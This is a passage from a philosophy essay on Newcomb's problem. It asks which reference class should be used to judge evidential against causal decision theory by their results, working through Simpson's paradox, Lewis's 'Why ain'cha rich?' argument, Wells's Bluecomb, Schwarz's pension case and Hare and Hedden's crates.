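# Which agents to compare when judging a decision policy by its results

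## Newcomb's problem and two ways to count its winners

Decision theory is the study of how an agent ought to choose, given what it believes and wants. Philosophers mostly defend its rules by arguing from general principles, but another obvious test is to look at how people who follow a rule fare. Suppose two groups of people who want only money face the same choice. The groups choose differently, and one ends up much richer. Does that count against what the poorer group did?

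Better results among the people who made a choice are often a good reason to make it. If commuters who take the coast road arrive twenty minutes earlier than commuters who take the hill road, a newcomer has a good reason to take the coast road. But suppose nearly everyone on the coast road owns a fast car, and among people with equally fast cars, those who take the hill road arrive slightly earlier. Then the newcomer should compare only drivers with similar cars. The *reference class* is the population whose results one uses to judge a choice, a rule or a probability. In this example, changing the reference class from all drivers to drivers with similar cars changes which road the newcomer should take.

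Hardly anyone would argue about which class to use in the roads example, but people have argued about which to use in Newcomb's problem for more than fifty years.

### The boxes and the two formulas

The physicist William Newcomb devised the puzzle, and Nozick (1969), in *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice*, introduced it to philosophy. An agent faces a transparent box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only the opaque box, as *one-boxers* do, or take both, as *two-boxers* do. Earlier, a predictor forecast the agent's choice. It put the million in the opaque box if it expected the agent to take only that box, and left the box empty if it expected the agent to take both. The agent knows all of this, and knows that the predictor is reliable.

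Nozick's predictor is almost certain to be right. Gallow's *Riches and Rationality* uses one that is 90% reliable, which makes the sums easier to follow and changes nothing important. Here, "90% reliable" means that the predictor was right about 90% of the agents who one-box and 90% of those who two-box.

| | The opaque box is full | The opaque box is empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take only the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
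| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The two columns are *states*, which are ways things might be that the agent's act cannot influence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gives the example of a student who reasons that studying is a waste of effort if he is going to pass his exam, and also if he is going to fail, so he had better not study. In a table with the columns "pass" and "fail", not studying does come out ahead in both, but the student has overlooked that studying affects which column he lands in. Newcomb's table doesn't have this defect, at least if "influence" means causal influence, because the money is already in the box or already absent from it. Taking both boxes pays $1,000 more in each column. An act that does better in every state *dominates* its rival, and this is the simplest argument for two-boxing.

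The simplest argument for one-boxing is that, given the predictor's record, taking only the opaque box gives an agent excellent evidence that it is a millionaire, and taking both gives it excellent evidence that it isn't.

Each argument has a general theory behind it. Write u(A, K) for how good it is for the agent to do act A in state K. The agents here care only about money and value every dollar alike, so u is just the payoff in dollars. *Evidential decision theory* (EDT) is the view that one should choose the act whose performance would be the best news about the outcome. Its followers weight each state by the probability of that state given the act:

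V(A) = Σ P(K | A) · u(A, K), summed over all states K.

With a 90% reliable predictor this gives

V(one box) = 0.9 × $1,000,000 + 0.1 × $0 = $900,000

V(both boxes) = 0.1 × $1,001,000 + 0.9 × $1,000 = $101,000.

*Causal decision theory* (CDT) is the family of views on which one should choose the act with the best expected effects, holding fixed what the act cannot influence. In the version used here, its followers weight each state by its plain probability, which is the same whichever act is under consideration:

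U(A) = Σ P(K) · u(A, K), again summed over all states K.

(Other versions replace P(K) with the probability that K would hold if the agent did A. In Newcomb's problem, all the versions lead to the same choice.) The problem doesn't specify the probability p that the box is full. U(one box) is p × $1,000,000, and U(both boxes) is p × $1,000,000 + $1,000, so U is $1,000 higher for taking both boxes, whatever p is.

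### Two thousand players

Now imagine that 1,000 one-boxers and 1,000 two-boxers have played, and that the predictor's success rate has come out at 90% in each group. (In a real run it would wander a little. The standard deviation of the number of successes in each group is about 9.5, far too small to matter below.) Sorting the players by what was in the opaque box gives this:

| | Full box | Empty box | All players |
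|---|---|---|---|
| One-boxers | 900 players with $1,000,000 each | 100 players with $0 each | 1,000 players, average $900,000 |
| Two-boxers | 100 players with $1,001,000 each | 900 players with $1,000 each | 1,000 players, average $101,000 |

The last column gives a *pooled comparison*, which averages each group's results over all states. One-boxers win it by $799,000, and the two averages are the two values of V. The first and second columns each give a *same-state comparison*, between agents whose boxes had the same content. Two-boxers win each of these by $1,000.

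The one-boxers opened 800 more full boxes than the two-boxers did, which is worth $800 million to the group, or $800,000 a head. Each one-boxer also gave up $1,000. The pooled gap of $799,000 is therefore the $800,000 difference in what the boxes held, minus the $1,000 lost through the choice itself. Both sides can accept this arithmetic, but they disagree about whether the $800,000 should count at all in assessing the choice.

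The pooled comparison can favour one-boxing even when the predictor is much less than 90% reliable. The thousand two-boxers' transparent boxes hold $1,000,000 in total, as much as one full opaque box, so the one-boxers come out ahead if they have at least two more full opaque boxes than the two-boxers. In expectation, any reliability above 50.05% is enough.

The same-state gap is even more stable, staying at $1,000 while the level of U changes with how common one-boxing is. Half of the 2,000 boxes are full, so an agent who knows only that it is one of these players, and not yet what it will choose, should set p at 0.5. That makes U $500,000 for one box and $501,000 for both. If there were only 100 one-boxers and 1,900 two-boxers, 90 + 190 = 280 boxes would be full, p would fall to 0.14, and the two values of U would fall to $140,000 and $141,000. V would not change for either act. For a single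 agent, the level of U also depends on how likely it thinks it is to one-box, a complication that Gallow discusses at length.

One could also sort the players by whether the predictor got them right. Among the correctly predicted players, the one-boxers have $1,000,000 each and the two-boxers $1,000. Among the wrongly predicted ones, the one-boxers have nothing and the two-boxers $1,001,000 each. Neither act dominates under this sorting. Worse, anyone who puts "right" and "wrong" into the formula for U as though they were states gets $900,000 for one-boxing and $101,000 for two-boxing, the same numbers as V, so the two theories seem to agree.

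It hasn't, because "the predictor was right" is not a state in the sense defined above. If the box is full, the agent makes the prediction right by taking one box and wrong by taking both, so its act influences whether the predictor was right. David Lewis, one of the founders of CDT, noticed that the formula for U gives different answers depending on how the possibilities are divided. He therefore allowed only divisions into complete hypotheses about how the things the agent cares about depend causally on its acts. In Newcomb's problem, those hypotheses amount to "full" and "empty". V needs no such restriction, since it comes out the same however the possibilities are divided. The causalist's case thus depends on a prior decision about which facts to hold fixed, and so does a same-state comparison.

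### Simpson's paradox

Statisticians have long known that one group can be ahead of another overall but behind it in every subgroup. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson's Paradox* (2021) defines the paradox as an association between two variables that appears, disappears or reverses when a population is divided into subpopulations. In early Covid-19 data, a higher share of patients died in Italy than in China, but within every age group the share was higher in China. G. U. Yule described the paradox in 1903, and E. H. Simpson's 1951 article gave it its name. *Simpson's Paradox*, a philosophical study of the paradox's logic, credits Nancy Cartwright and Brian Skyrms with reviving philosophers' interest around 1980, when Skyrms also published one of the first versions of CDT.

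A reversal can occur because a group's overall average is a weighted average of its results in the parts, and the two groups can have different weights. One-boxers have 90% of their weight on the rich column, while two-boxers have only 10%. If both groups had the same weights, there would be no reversal. For example, if the predictor had tossed a coin for each player, about half the boxes in each group would be full, and in expectation two-boxers would be $1,000 ahead in the pooled comparison, as they are in the other two. A reversal is possible only when the variable used to sort the results is correlated with the act, as it is in Newcomb's problem because the predictor is reliable.

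The numbers alone don't determine which comparison to use, as two medical examples in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on Simpson's paradox show. The first uses Simpson's own figures. Half of the treated patients and half of the untreated patients recover, so the treatment looks useless. But among men, about 61% recover with treatment and 57% without, and among women, about 44% and 40%. Here one should compare treated and untreated patients within each sex, because women are more likely to take the treatment and less likely to recover either way. Pooling the sexes mixes up the effect of the drug with the effect of being a woman.

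The second example concerns birth control pills and thrombosis, a blood-clotting condition. The pill promotes thrombosis through a chemical in the blood, but it also prevents pregnancy, which is another cause of thrombosis. Sorting women by whether they became pregnant would leave out part of the pill's net effect, because preventing pregnancy is one of the ways the pill affects thrombosis. Any set of data that could come from a case with the first example's causal structure could also come from a case with the second's, so one has to know what causes what to decide whether to split the data.

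The content of the box resembles the patient's sex in that it was there before the choice, and the choice doesn't affect it. This seems to settle the matter in favor of comparing results separately for each possible content of the box, and therefore of taking both boxes. The formula for U even has the same form as the correction that epidemiologists make in such cases, where they average the results within each subpopulation, weighted by its share of the whole.

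But according to the encyclopedia entry, the advice to split presupposes that the aim is to find out what a treatment causes. An epidemiologist has that aim. CDT and EDT disagree about whether an agent in front of two boxes should have it too, or should prefer the act that is the best news. They don't disagree about the causal facts. The one-boxer in Gallow's dialogue grants that leaving the thousand behind did not cause the million to be there. So agreement about causes doesn't settle which comparison to use here, as it does in the medical examples.

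L. J. Savage's *sure-thing principle* also fails to provide neutral ground. According to the principle, if you would prefer one act to another on learning that some event had happened, and also on learning that it hadn't, you should prefer it without knowing. The statistician Colin Blyth argued in 1972 that Simpson's paradox is a counterexample, since a treatment can have the better record in each of two hospitals and the worse record overall. The study *Simpson's Paradox* judges the alleged counterexamples spurious. Judea Pearl, who developed much of the modern mathematics of causal inference, has proved a version of the principle that holds if the act does not change how the population divides into its parts. One-boxing meets this condition if "change" means "cause to change". An evidentialist can accept the theorem and still deny that a proof about causal effects settles which act an agent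 should prefer.

### "Why ain'cha rich?"

Lewis, in *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981), reported a taunt that two-boxers like him had to put up with: if you're so smart, why aren't you rich? The *"Why ain'cha rich?" argument* is the taunt made into an inference. With the numbers used here it goes like this:

1. Agents who take one box end up with $900,000 on average, and agents who take both end up with $101,000.
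2. An agent facing the boxes knows this before it chooses.
3. So it is irrational for that agent to take both boxes.

The argument compares average returns, so it isn't undermined by the hundred of the thousand two-boxers who get $1,001,000, more than any one-boxer gets. In Gallow's dialogue, the one-boxer appeals to the law of large numbers, which says that as an agent repeats the same choice, its average return becomes ever more likely to be close to its expected return. In the long run, the effect of luck on the average disappears. People who became poor through something they could not have foreseen may still have chosen well, but the second premise rules out this excuse for the two-boxers, who foresaw that they would end up poorer.

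Both sides accept the premises but disagree about the step to the conclusion, which assumes that the pooled population is the right reference class. One-boxers defend that assumption by saying that everyone in the pool faced the same choice with the same evidence. Two-boxers reply that most one-boxers, unlike most two-boxers, had a million dollars in front of them. Lewis regretfully called the result a standoff.

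The predictor's reliability already depends on a reference class. In Nozick's version of the puzzle, the agent trusts the predictor partly because it has often been right about other people, "many of whom are similar to you". In that version, the 90% in the formula for V comes from other people's results, so its accuracy depends on how similar those people are to the agent.

The choice of population raises two more questions, neither of which depends on how one sorts the boxes. The first is whether to count only the agents who actually reached a given situation or also those who might have reached it but never did. The second is whether to compare acts, as both formulas do, or whole decision procedures. Comparing procedures is the natural choice for anyone who thinks an agent should decide as though it were choosing the output of its own decision algorithm, as in the logical decision theories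 described in the Alignment Forum article *Newcomb's Problem*.

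## Comparing everyone who faced the same choice

Arif Ahmed and Huw Price give a careful recent version of the argument from riches in *Arntzenius on “Why ain’cha rich?”* (2011). They were replying to Frank Arntzenius, who had described a betting game in which, he claimed, people who follow EDT predictably do worse than people who follow CDT. They objected, among other things, that Arntzenius had averaged over "an inappropriate population of acts". So they need a view about which population is appropriate, and their own argument has to be consistent with it.

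Weatherson (2024), in *Why Ain’t Evidentialists Rich?*, sets out that argument in four steps. In paraphrase:

1. In Newcomb problems, one-boxing has a higher average return than two-boxing.
2. Everyone can see that this is so.
3. So one-boxing foreseeably does better than two-boxing.
4. So CDT commits anyone who faces Newcomb's problem to the foreseeably worse option.

Ahmed and Price then conclude that it is rational to do what CDT forbids, since everyone knows that it will do better on average.

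The first two steps are not in dispute, and the third combines them. The fourth step is harder to justify, because it applies a group's average to anyone who faces the boxes. If an agent knew something about her situation that most of the group didn't know about theirs, the group's average might be a bad forecast of her own return. The argument therefore needs an account of whose results an agent may use to forecast her own.

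### What makes two choices the same

Gallow shows the need for such an account with a game that his one-boxer, Erica, and his two-boxer, Chloe, played earlier. Both boxes were transparent. The left box held $1 million if the predictor expected the player to take only that box, and nothing if it expected the player to take both. Erica and Chloe each saw an empty left box. A third player, Fred, saw $1 million in his, took only that box and left $1,000 behind.

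Erica agrees that Fred did the wrong thing. But Fred ended up richer, so Chloe asks why his riches don't count as evidence of his rationality if Erica's count as evidence of hers. Allan Gibbard and William Harper made this point against one-boxers in 1978. Erica answers that she and Fred faced different choices. On her view, two agents face the same choice only if they have the same options, evidence, probabilities and desires. Fred could see a million dollars and she could see an empty box, so they had different evidence.

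Gallow notes that Erica's views agree with those in section 7.3 of Ahmed's book *Evidence, Decision and Causality* (2014). Her criterion isn't just a device for getting rid of Fred, since one can find a reason for each of its four parts:

- *Options.* The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, in a blog post on that chapter of Ahmed's book, imagines a dinner at which known supporters of CDT choose from a five-star menu and known supporters of EDT choose between rotten rat meat and stale bread. The first group eats better, but that is no evidence for CDT.
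- *Evidence.* Fred's case shows why this matters.
- *Probabilities.* A player who thinks that the "predictor" just tosses a coin should take both boxes according to EDT as well as CDT, so his poverty says nothing about which theory is right.
- *Desires.* A player who needs $1,000 for the rent tonight, and has no use for anything more, can make sure of it by taking both boxes. It would be silly to criticize him for having less money than a one-boxer.

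In Newcomb's problem, the criterion puts one-boxers and two-boxers into a single class. Each player sees $1,000 and a closed box, may take one box or both, knows the predictor's record and wants money. The contents of the closed boxes differ, but no player can see inside, so they all have the same evidence. According to Schwarz, Ahmed thinks the only relevant statistics are those that sort decision situations by the agent's information at the time of choice. Sorting that way keeps all two thousand players in one group, in which the one-boxers have the higher average payoff.

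Agents who face Newcomb's problem may not have the same probabilities, because they may expect to choose differently. Suppose one agent is 95% sure that she will one-box, and another is 95% sure that she will two-box. With a 90% reliable predictor, the first should give a probability of 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.86 to her box being full, and the second should give 0.14. Ahmed had complained that a two-stage game in which evidentialists do worse is unfair because evidentialists and causalists begin it with different beliefs about what they will do later. Weatherson replies that if such differences make a comparison unfair, the comparison in Newcomb's problem is unfair too.

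An evidentialist can answer that the two agents agree about the *conditional* probabilities. Both think that the box is 90% likely to be full given that they one-box, and 10% likely given that they two-box. Erica calculates the expected return of each act from those numbers alone, so the agents share all the probabilities that matter to her calculation. A causalist uses the unconditional probability that the box is full, and the agents disagree about that. So it's not clear that one can apply the criterion without first deciding which probabilities a rational agent should use.

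Still, sorting agents by their evidence is appealing because an agent facing the boxes knows what evidence she has, but can't tell whether she belongs with the players whose boxes are full or those whose boxes are empty. According to Schwarz, Ahmed grants that two-boxing is best in the agent's actual situation but thinks that this "looks beside the point". Ahmed objects that causalists merely have an intuition that they should care how things would be if they acted otherwise, and that people who act on it consistently do worse. Causalists can reply that the agent doesn't need to know which situation she is in, since two-boxing is better whether the box is full or empty.

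### Why evidentialists use the long run

A lucky two-boxer with $1,001,000 doesn't embarrass Erica, because she compares averages over many repetitions of the choice.

Comparing one one-boxer with one two-boxer shows how much luck matters, assuming the predictor's mistakes are independent. After one round, the two-boxer is richer if the predictor was wrong about at least one of them. This has probability 1 − 0.9² = 0.19, so a critic who judged by one round would favour two-boxing about one time in five. After ten rounds each, the two-boxer has more in total only if the predictor was wrong at least ten times out of twenty, which has a probability of about seven in a million.

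By the law of large numbers, the average payoff from either act approaches its expected value as the number of rounds grows. The payoff has a standard deviation of $300,000 per round, so the average over *n* rounds has a standard deviation of $300,000/√*n*. That is $30,000 after a hundred rounds and $3,000 after ten thousand, while the expected returns of the two acts differ by $799,000.

Each round must repeat the same choice. Wells ensures this in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem* by stipulating that his repeat players always believe they are making a one-off decision and forget earlier rounds and their results. If they remembered, a two-boxer who had found fifty empty boxes in a row would have different evidence from a beginner, and by Erica's own criterion would no longer be facing the same choice.

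Newcomb's agent chooses only once, and the law alone doesn't imply anything about what to do in a single choice. Erica therefore adds the principle that whatever is rational to choose once is rational to choose repeatedly, provided the choice really is the same each time. She can then imagine repeating the choice, which replaces a choice under uncertainty with one whose result is nearly certain. In her view, an agent chooses rationally if and only if nobody else facing the same choice would be expected to make more money over the long run. For agents who value every dollar alike, this principle seems sensible to me.

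But the law of large numbers doesn't settle which long run she should imagine. Averages converge to the expected return under whatever probabilities govern the rounds. In Erica's series, the box is full in 90% of the rounds in which the agent one-boxes and in 10% of the rounds in which she two-boxes. One could also imagine an endless series in which the content of the box never changes. There, two-boxers average exactly $1,000 more than one-boxers, whether the box is always full or always empty. Ahmed discusses such series in a footnote that Schwarz cites, and objects that there is no "non-question-begging justification" for treating them as significant. He may be right, but the law of large numbers gives no reason to prefer Erica's series to this one, since luck averages out in both.

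### Could a predictor enrich the agents whom EDT calls irrational?

Two-boxers say that the riches were reserved for the irrational. Lewis wondered whether one-boxers could be persuaded to accept the general point behind this reply. Perhaps everyone should agree that a good enough predictor could arrange for irrational people to get rich, whatever rationality turns out to be. If so, one-boxers would have to admit that, even by their own standard of rationality, getting rich in a foreseeable way doesn't prove that someone is rational.

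Lewis tests this by changing what the predictor rewards. In the ordinary problem, it rewards one-boxing, which CDT counts as irrational. In the new problem, it announces that it will leave a million if and only if it predicts that the agent will choose whichever act *EDT* counts as irrational. If EDT counts neither act as irrational, the predictor will never leave a million. The predictor is as reliable as before, and the agent believes the announcement.

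Which act is irrational according to EDT in this new problem? A 0.001 chance of the million is worth as much as the certain thousand. So EDT favours one-boxing just when the probability of a full box given one-boxing exceeds its probability given two-boxing by more than 0.001, and the acts tie when the difference is exactly 0.001. Lewis goes through the three possibilities for a nearly perfect predictor. With a 90% reliable one they look like this:

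| Suppose that, by EDT, ... | The predictor leaves the million ... | Value of one box | Value of both boxes | So, by EDT, ... |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| one-boxing is irrational | when it predicts one-boxing | $900,000 | $101,000 | two-boxing is irrational |
| neither act is irrational | never | $0 | $1,000 | one-boxing is irrational |
| two-boxing is irrational | when it predicts two-boxing | $100,000 | $901,000 | one-boxing is irrational |

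If one-boxing is irrational, the predictor rewards it, and the reward makes it the better act, which contradicts the assumption. The same reasoning rules out two-boxing being irrational. If the acts are tied, the opaque box is always empty, so taking both boxes is better by $1,000 and the acts are not tied. These are the only three possibilities, so the problem Lewis tried to describe is impossible.

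This works even if the predictor is far from perfect. If its reliability is *r*, the supposition that one-boxing is irrational is consistent only if *r* < 1 − *r* + 0.001, which means *r* is below 50.05%. One-boxers win the pooled comparison when *r* is above that same threshold.

No such contradiction arises for CDT. When the predictor in the ordinary problem announces that it will reward one-boxers, it changes the probability of a full box given each act, but the U of two-boxing is still $1,000 higher than that of one-boxing. One-boxing can therefore be both irrational according to CDT and foreseeably lucrative. An act that is irrational according to EDT can be lucrative only by surprise, for example if the predictor lies about its policy. Evidentialists can then say that they chose well on the information they had, which two-boxers in Newcomb's problem can't say about the missing million.

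Some people suggested to Lewis that the new problem is possible after all, and that EDT and CDT both favour taking both boxes in it. They imagined an agent who reasons: "I'm going to do what EDT counts as rational. That makes it almost certain that there's no million for me. So the rational thing is to take both boxes and get my thousand." This agent is certain that she won't take only one box. The probability that the box is full given that she takes only one is then undefined, because calculating it would mean dividing by zero. So no contradiction follows from the claim that this probability is high.

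Lewis answered that an agent who is still deliberating isn't yet sure what she will do. If she were sure, she would have no decision left to make, and EDT's distinction between rational and irrational acts would be undefined in her situation. While she deliberates, she must be uncertain about her beliefs, about what she wants, or about which standards of rationality she will follow, and Lewis thinks the last is the most plausible here. So we can't suppose both that she is deliberating and that she is already sure she will do what EDT counts as rational.

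I think the objection is weak even if one doubts this account of deliberation, because the objection requires complete certainty. If the agent has even a one-in-a-million chance of taking only one box, the conditional probability is defined and the contradiction returns. The objectors also need to say that EDT counts one-boxing as irrational, and they have no basis for saying so if the value of one-boxing is undefined.

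Lewis had hoped to show that both sides must accept the two-boxers' moral, but he found, to his regret, that one-boxers can consistently reject it. He called the dispute a standoff because the two sides can go on disagreeing about whether the one-boxers' wealth proves anything. His proof shows only that the one-boxers' position is consistent, and it concerns a single choice. Weatherson and Wells have since described games with several stages in which, they argue, evidentialists foreseeably end up poorer.

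### Does the argument assume its conclusion?

Lewis's proof can also make the argument from riches look circular. If "foreseeably" means "in expectation, given the act", then nobody can foreseeably beat an evidentialist at a single choice, because evidentialists maximize that expectation.

Wells makes the charge against a short version of the argument. Its premises are that one-boxing uniquely maximizes expected return and that an option is rational if and only if it maximizes expected return, and it concludes that one-boxing is the only rational option. As Wells points out, an option's "expected return" here is just its V, so the second premise amounts to the claim that rational agents maximize V, which causalists deny. Wells's version is fair, since Ahmed (2019), in *Frankfurt cases and the Newcomb Problem*, himself describes the argument as the claim that one-boxing maximizes expected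 return, and calls it probably the most popular argument for one-boxing.

Ahmed and Price's four steps don't mention expected return, but Schwarz argues that the word "foreseeably" raises the same problem. In the game with two transparent boxes, suppose some players always take only the left box, whether or not they can see a million in it. These players usually find a million there. Evidentialists take both boxes whatever they see, so they usually find the left box empty and get $1,000. If raw statistics about everyone who plays a game can refute a theory, these statistics refute EDT. Ahmed avoids this by judging what is foreseeable on the agent's evidence at the time of choice. An agent who sees that the left box is empty can't foresee getting a million, whatever she does. But evaluating acts by their expected payoff on that evidence, using ordinary conditional probabilities, is already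 applying EDT. Schwarz concludes that the argument, understood this way, has EDT as a premise.

This seems right to me, although it doesn't help CDT. Schwarz prefers to sort decision situations by all the relevant facts outside the agent's control, including what is in the opaque box, and he admits that he has no neutral justification for that either. It is also hard to give up on success as a standard altogether. When Erica presses her, Chloe considers denying that choosing rationally has any connection to the goods one can expect to end up with, but finds this too drastic. Most people would probably agree with her. But the vague idea that rational money-seekers should tend to get money doesn't determine whose money to compare.

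Wells thinks one-boxers should restate the argument as an *inference to the best explanation*, in which one accepts a hypothesis because it explains a known fact better than its rivals do. The fact here is that agents who follow EDT in Newcomb's problem are richer, on average, than agents who follow CDT. The proposed explanation is that EDT gives rational advice and CDT irrational advice.

The restated argument is no longer circular in the obvious way. Causalists can accept the fact to be explained, since it is only about dollars, and nobody has to define rationality as maximizing expected return. The restatement also makes it clearer that the two sides should argue about whether its explanation is better than the alternatives. In the coast road example, faster cars explained the shorter travel times better than the road itself did. Wells himself rejects the restated argument because he thinks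 the one-boxers' wealth is better explained by the fact that most of them had a million dollars in front of them before they chose.

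## Comparing only agents who had the same money in front of them

How much a player wins depends on both her choice and what the boxes hold when she chooses. Causalists say that a test of her choice should therefore compare her only with players whose boxes held the same amount. Two-boxers win $1,000 more than one-boxers in that comparison, and the one-boxers' millions show only that most one-boxers had more money in their boxes.

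### Wishing for someone else's options

Gibbard and Harper (1978), in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*, were the first to answer the argument from riches in this way. They hold that someone weighing a major decision should ask what would happen if she performed each act. A two-boxer who opens an empty box would have gone home with nothing if she had left the $1,000 behind, so her choice didn't cost her a million dollars. Gibbard and Harper conclude that if a predictor is good at predicting people and pays well for predicted irrationality, irrational people will get rich.

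Lewis said that two-boxers never had any choice about whether to have a million, because there were no millions in front of them when they chose. He also proposed saying that the predictor "pre-rewards" irrationality, because "reward" might suggest that the irrational choice causes the payment.

"Never" is too strong, because one in ten two-boxers finds a full box when the predictor is 90% reliable. But Lewis's reply only requires that one-boxers had full boxes much more often than two-boxers, which is true.

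Ahmed calls this reply the *opportunity defence* and cites James Joyce's book *The Foundations of Causal Decision Theory* (1999) for it. Joyce imagines a one-boxer asking a two-boxer whether she wishes she were more like the one-boxer. Joyce says the two-boxer can admit that she does, because she is wishing for the one-boxer's options, not endorsing her choice. Similarly, someone might envy a neighbour for inheriting a house without wanting to copy the neighbour's decision to sell it for half its value.

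### Bluecomb

Wells supports the defence with a game he calls Bluecomb. The boxes are the same as in Newcomb's problem, but an observer replaces the predictor. He looked at the player yesterday and put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if he judged that she had blue eyes. Otherwise he left it empty. Suppose that blue-eyed players happen to take one box and green-eyed players take both.

If the observer is right about 90% of the players of each colour, a thousand blue-eyed one-boxers will average $900,000 and a thousand green-eyed two-boxers will average $101,000. These are the same averages as in Newcomb's problem. But the blue-eyed players are making a mistake. They know their eye colour, the observer looked at nothing else, and they would average $901,000 if they took both boxes.

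Wells imagines an "insane theory" that recommends taking one box in Bluecomb and a "sane theory" that recommends taking both. Followers of the insane theory are richer on average because they tend to have blue eyes, and the observer gives people with blue eyes a million dollars to choose from. It would be a bad explanation of their wealth to say that the insane theory gives rational advice, so their wealth doesn't show that one should follow it.

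Wells applies the lesson to Newcomb's problem by supposing that the predictor scans players' brains. It predicts that a player will one-box if and only if the scan shows a neural property, E. Its predictions are reliable because one-boxers tend to have E and two-boxers tend to lack it. On this account, E plays the same role as blue eyes in Bluecomb. One-boxers are richer because the predictor fills the opaque box for players with E, and among those players, anyone who takes both boxes gets $1,000 more than anyone who takes one.

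Wells still thinks results tell us something about rationality when everyone had an equal opportunity to succeed, as in a game he calls Coin Toss. A distributor tosses a fair coin and puts a $6,000 check in a box if it lands heads, or a $4,000 invoice if it lands tails. The player can buy the box for $3,000 or take it for free.

| | Heads | Tails | Monthly average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy the box | +$3,000 | −$7,000 | −$2,000 |
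| Take it for free | +$6,000 | −$4,000 | +$1,000 |

A player who buys the box every month loses $2,000 a month on average, while a player who takes it for free gains $1,000. The coin's odds are the same for both players, so over many months they get about the same number of checks. The gap between them is $3,000 in each column as well as on average. Here the players' wealth does reflect how well they chose.

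EDT and CDT agree that one shouldn't pay $3,000 for something free, and we don't need a long run of results to see this. So Coin Toss can't favour either theory, although Wells then adds a predictor to the game in a way that makes evidentialists lose money. A fair comparison is harder to define in Newcomb's problem. In Gallow's dialogue, Chloe objects that Erica compares people who had different opportunities, and Erica presses her to say which comparison would be fair.

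### A pension that makes two-boxers rich

If one-boxers owe their wealth to the way the predictor pays out, a different payment scheme should be able to make two-boxers rich instead. Schwarz describes one in *Poor one-boxers* (2012). A pensioner cares only about how much money she can spend today. Every day a psychologist, who predicts with about 99% accuracy, studies her brain and offers her a small Newcomb problem. The transparent box holds $10. The opaque box holds $100 if he expects her to take only that box, and is empty otherwise. Each morning, before the offer, she receives $1,000 if she took both boxes the day before, and $100 if she took one.

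She already has her morning payment when she chooses, so her choice neither affects it nor gives her evidence about it. EDT therefore recommends one box and CDT recommends both, as usual. A pensioner who follows EDT has $200 to spend on most days and $100 when the psychologist predicts wrongly. One who follows CDT has $1,010 on most days and occasionally $1,110.

Schwarz, a two-boxer himself, says it would be unfair for two-boxers to gloat about this. They don't care about tomorrow, so they don't take both boxes for the sake of tomorrow's payment. The scheme just happens to favour them. Someone might object that the one-boxer's poverty still results from her own earlier choices, so Schwarz adds a version with an endless row of copies of the player. Each copy's payment depends on what the previous copy did, so nobody's choices affect her own payments.

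Evidentialists have a good answer, which is to compare only players who received the same payment that morning, but it looks a lot like the answer causalists give in Newcomb's problem. Averaged over all days, the one-boxer has $199 and the two-boxer $1,011, a difference of $812 in the two-boxer's favor. But among players who received $100, one-boxers average $199 and two-boxers $111. Among those who received $1,000, the averages are $1,099 and $1,011. One-boxers are $88 ahead in both groups.

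So an evidentialist has to sort players by what they had in front of them in this case, and she can't object to doing so in general. She has to say that it is fair to sort by the morning payment, which players know when they choose, but not by the content of a closed box, which they don't know. Schwarz claims only to come close to the case Lewis thought impossible, because the scheme doesn't reward the choice the pensioner is now making and so gives her no evidence that would make two-boxing rational by EDT's standards.

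### Is a prediction like an eye colour?

The obvious weak point of Bluecomb is that players don't choose their eye colour, whereas in Newcomb's problem they do choose how many boxes to take, and the prediction tracks that choice. A blue-eyed player who decides to take both boxes next month can expect to find the million still there, but a habitual one-boxer in Newcomb's problem who decides to do the same can expect an empty box.

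A causalist will reply that this describes what correlates with the player's decision, not what the decision causes. The scan took place yesterday, and nothing she does today can change whether her brain had E then, so E is as far outside her control as her eye colour. This is right about causes, but one-boxers have never disputed it.

Players' knowledge of their own eye colour causes more trouble for the analogy. Wells grants that, because of this knowledge, EDT recommends *both* boxes in Bluecomb. Once a player knows that her eyes are blue, taking one box gives her no further evidence about what the observer saw (her knowledge "screens off" the act). So the insane theory is not EDT. Blue-eyed and green-eyed players also don't face the same choice by the criterion that Gallow's one-boxer Erica uses, because they have different evidence. Evidentialists can reject the argument for the insane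 theory and keep their own argument.

One could repair the analogy by hiding the players' eye colours from them. Suppose that 90% of one-boxers and 10% of two-boxers have blue eyes, that no player knows her own colour, and that the observer is 90% reliable. Given that a player takes one box, the probability that it is full is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. Given that she takes both, it is 0.18. V is then $820,000 for one box and $181,000 for both, so EDT recommends taking one. The case now resembles Newcomb's problem, but people no longer all agree that one-boxing is a mistake. Some will find this recommendation absurd, while committed evidentialists will probably accept it for the same reason they accept it in Newcomb's problem.

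Bluecomb is still useful against anyone who thinks greater average wealth is enough to vindicate a theory, but it doesn't refute someone who compares only players with the same evidence.

Both sides might agree that a comparison between two agents is fair only if their circumstances are alike in everything except their acts and whatever their acts make a difference to. This rule excludes the original Bluecomb comparison, since taking a box makes no difference of any kind to a known eye colour. In Newcomb's problem, the result depends on what "make a difference" means. If it means "cause", the content of the box has to stay fixed, and two-boxers win. If it means "provide evidence about", the content may vary with the act, and one-boxers win.

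A causalist who let the content vary would have to understand difference-making as an evidentialist does, so she would have given up CDT before the argument from riches began. The argument therefore gives her no new reason to worry. The opportunity defence is equally unlikely to persuade an evidentialist.

Caspar Hare and Brian Hedden tried to break this deadlock in 2016 with a game in which causalists do worse on the pooled comparison and no better when compared only with agents who had the same money in front of them. A perfect predictor fills three crates, and the player may take one. If it foresees that she will take A, then A holds $1,000,000 and B holds more. If it foresees B, then C holds more than B, and A holds the same as B. If it foresees C, all three are empty. A causalist rules out A, because B never holds less and sometimes holds more. Since she knows this about herself, she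 can be sure that the predictor didn't foresee A. In the remaining cases, C never holds less than B and sometimes holds more, so she takes C and gets nothing, while people who take A get $1,000,000 each.

Every choice pays nothing when the crates are empty, so she did no better than an A-taker would have done with the same crates. Hare and Hedden concluded that there is no standoff in this game. But she doesn't need to have done better to answer their complaint that she did *worse*, which is true only if we compare her with people whose crates had money in them. Wells likewise thinks that his reply to the usual argument also answers theirs.

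### Outlets that deliver shocks

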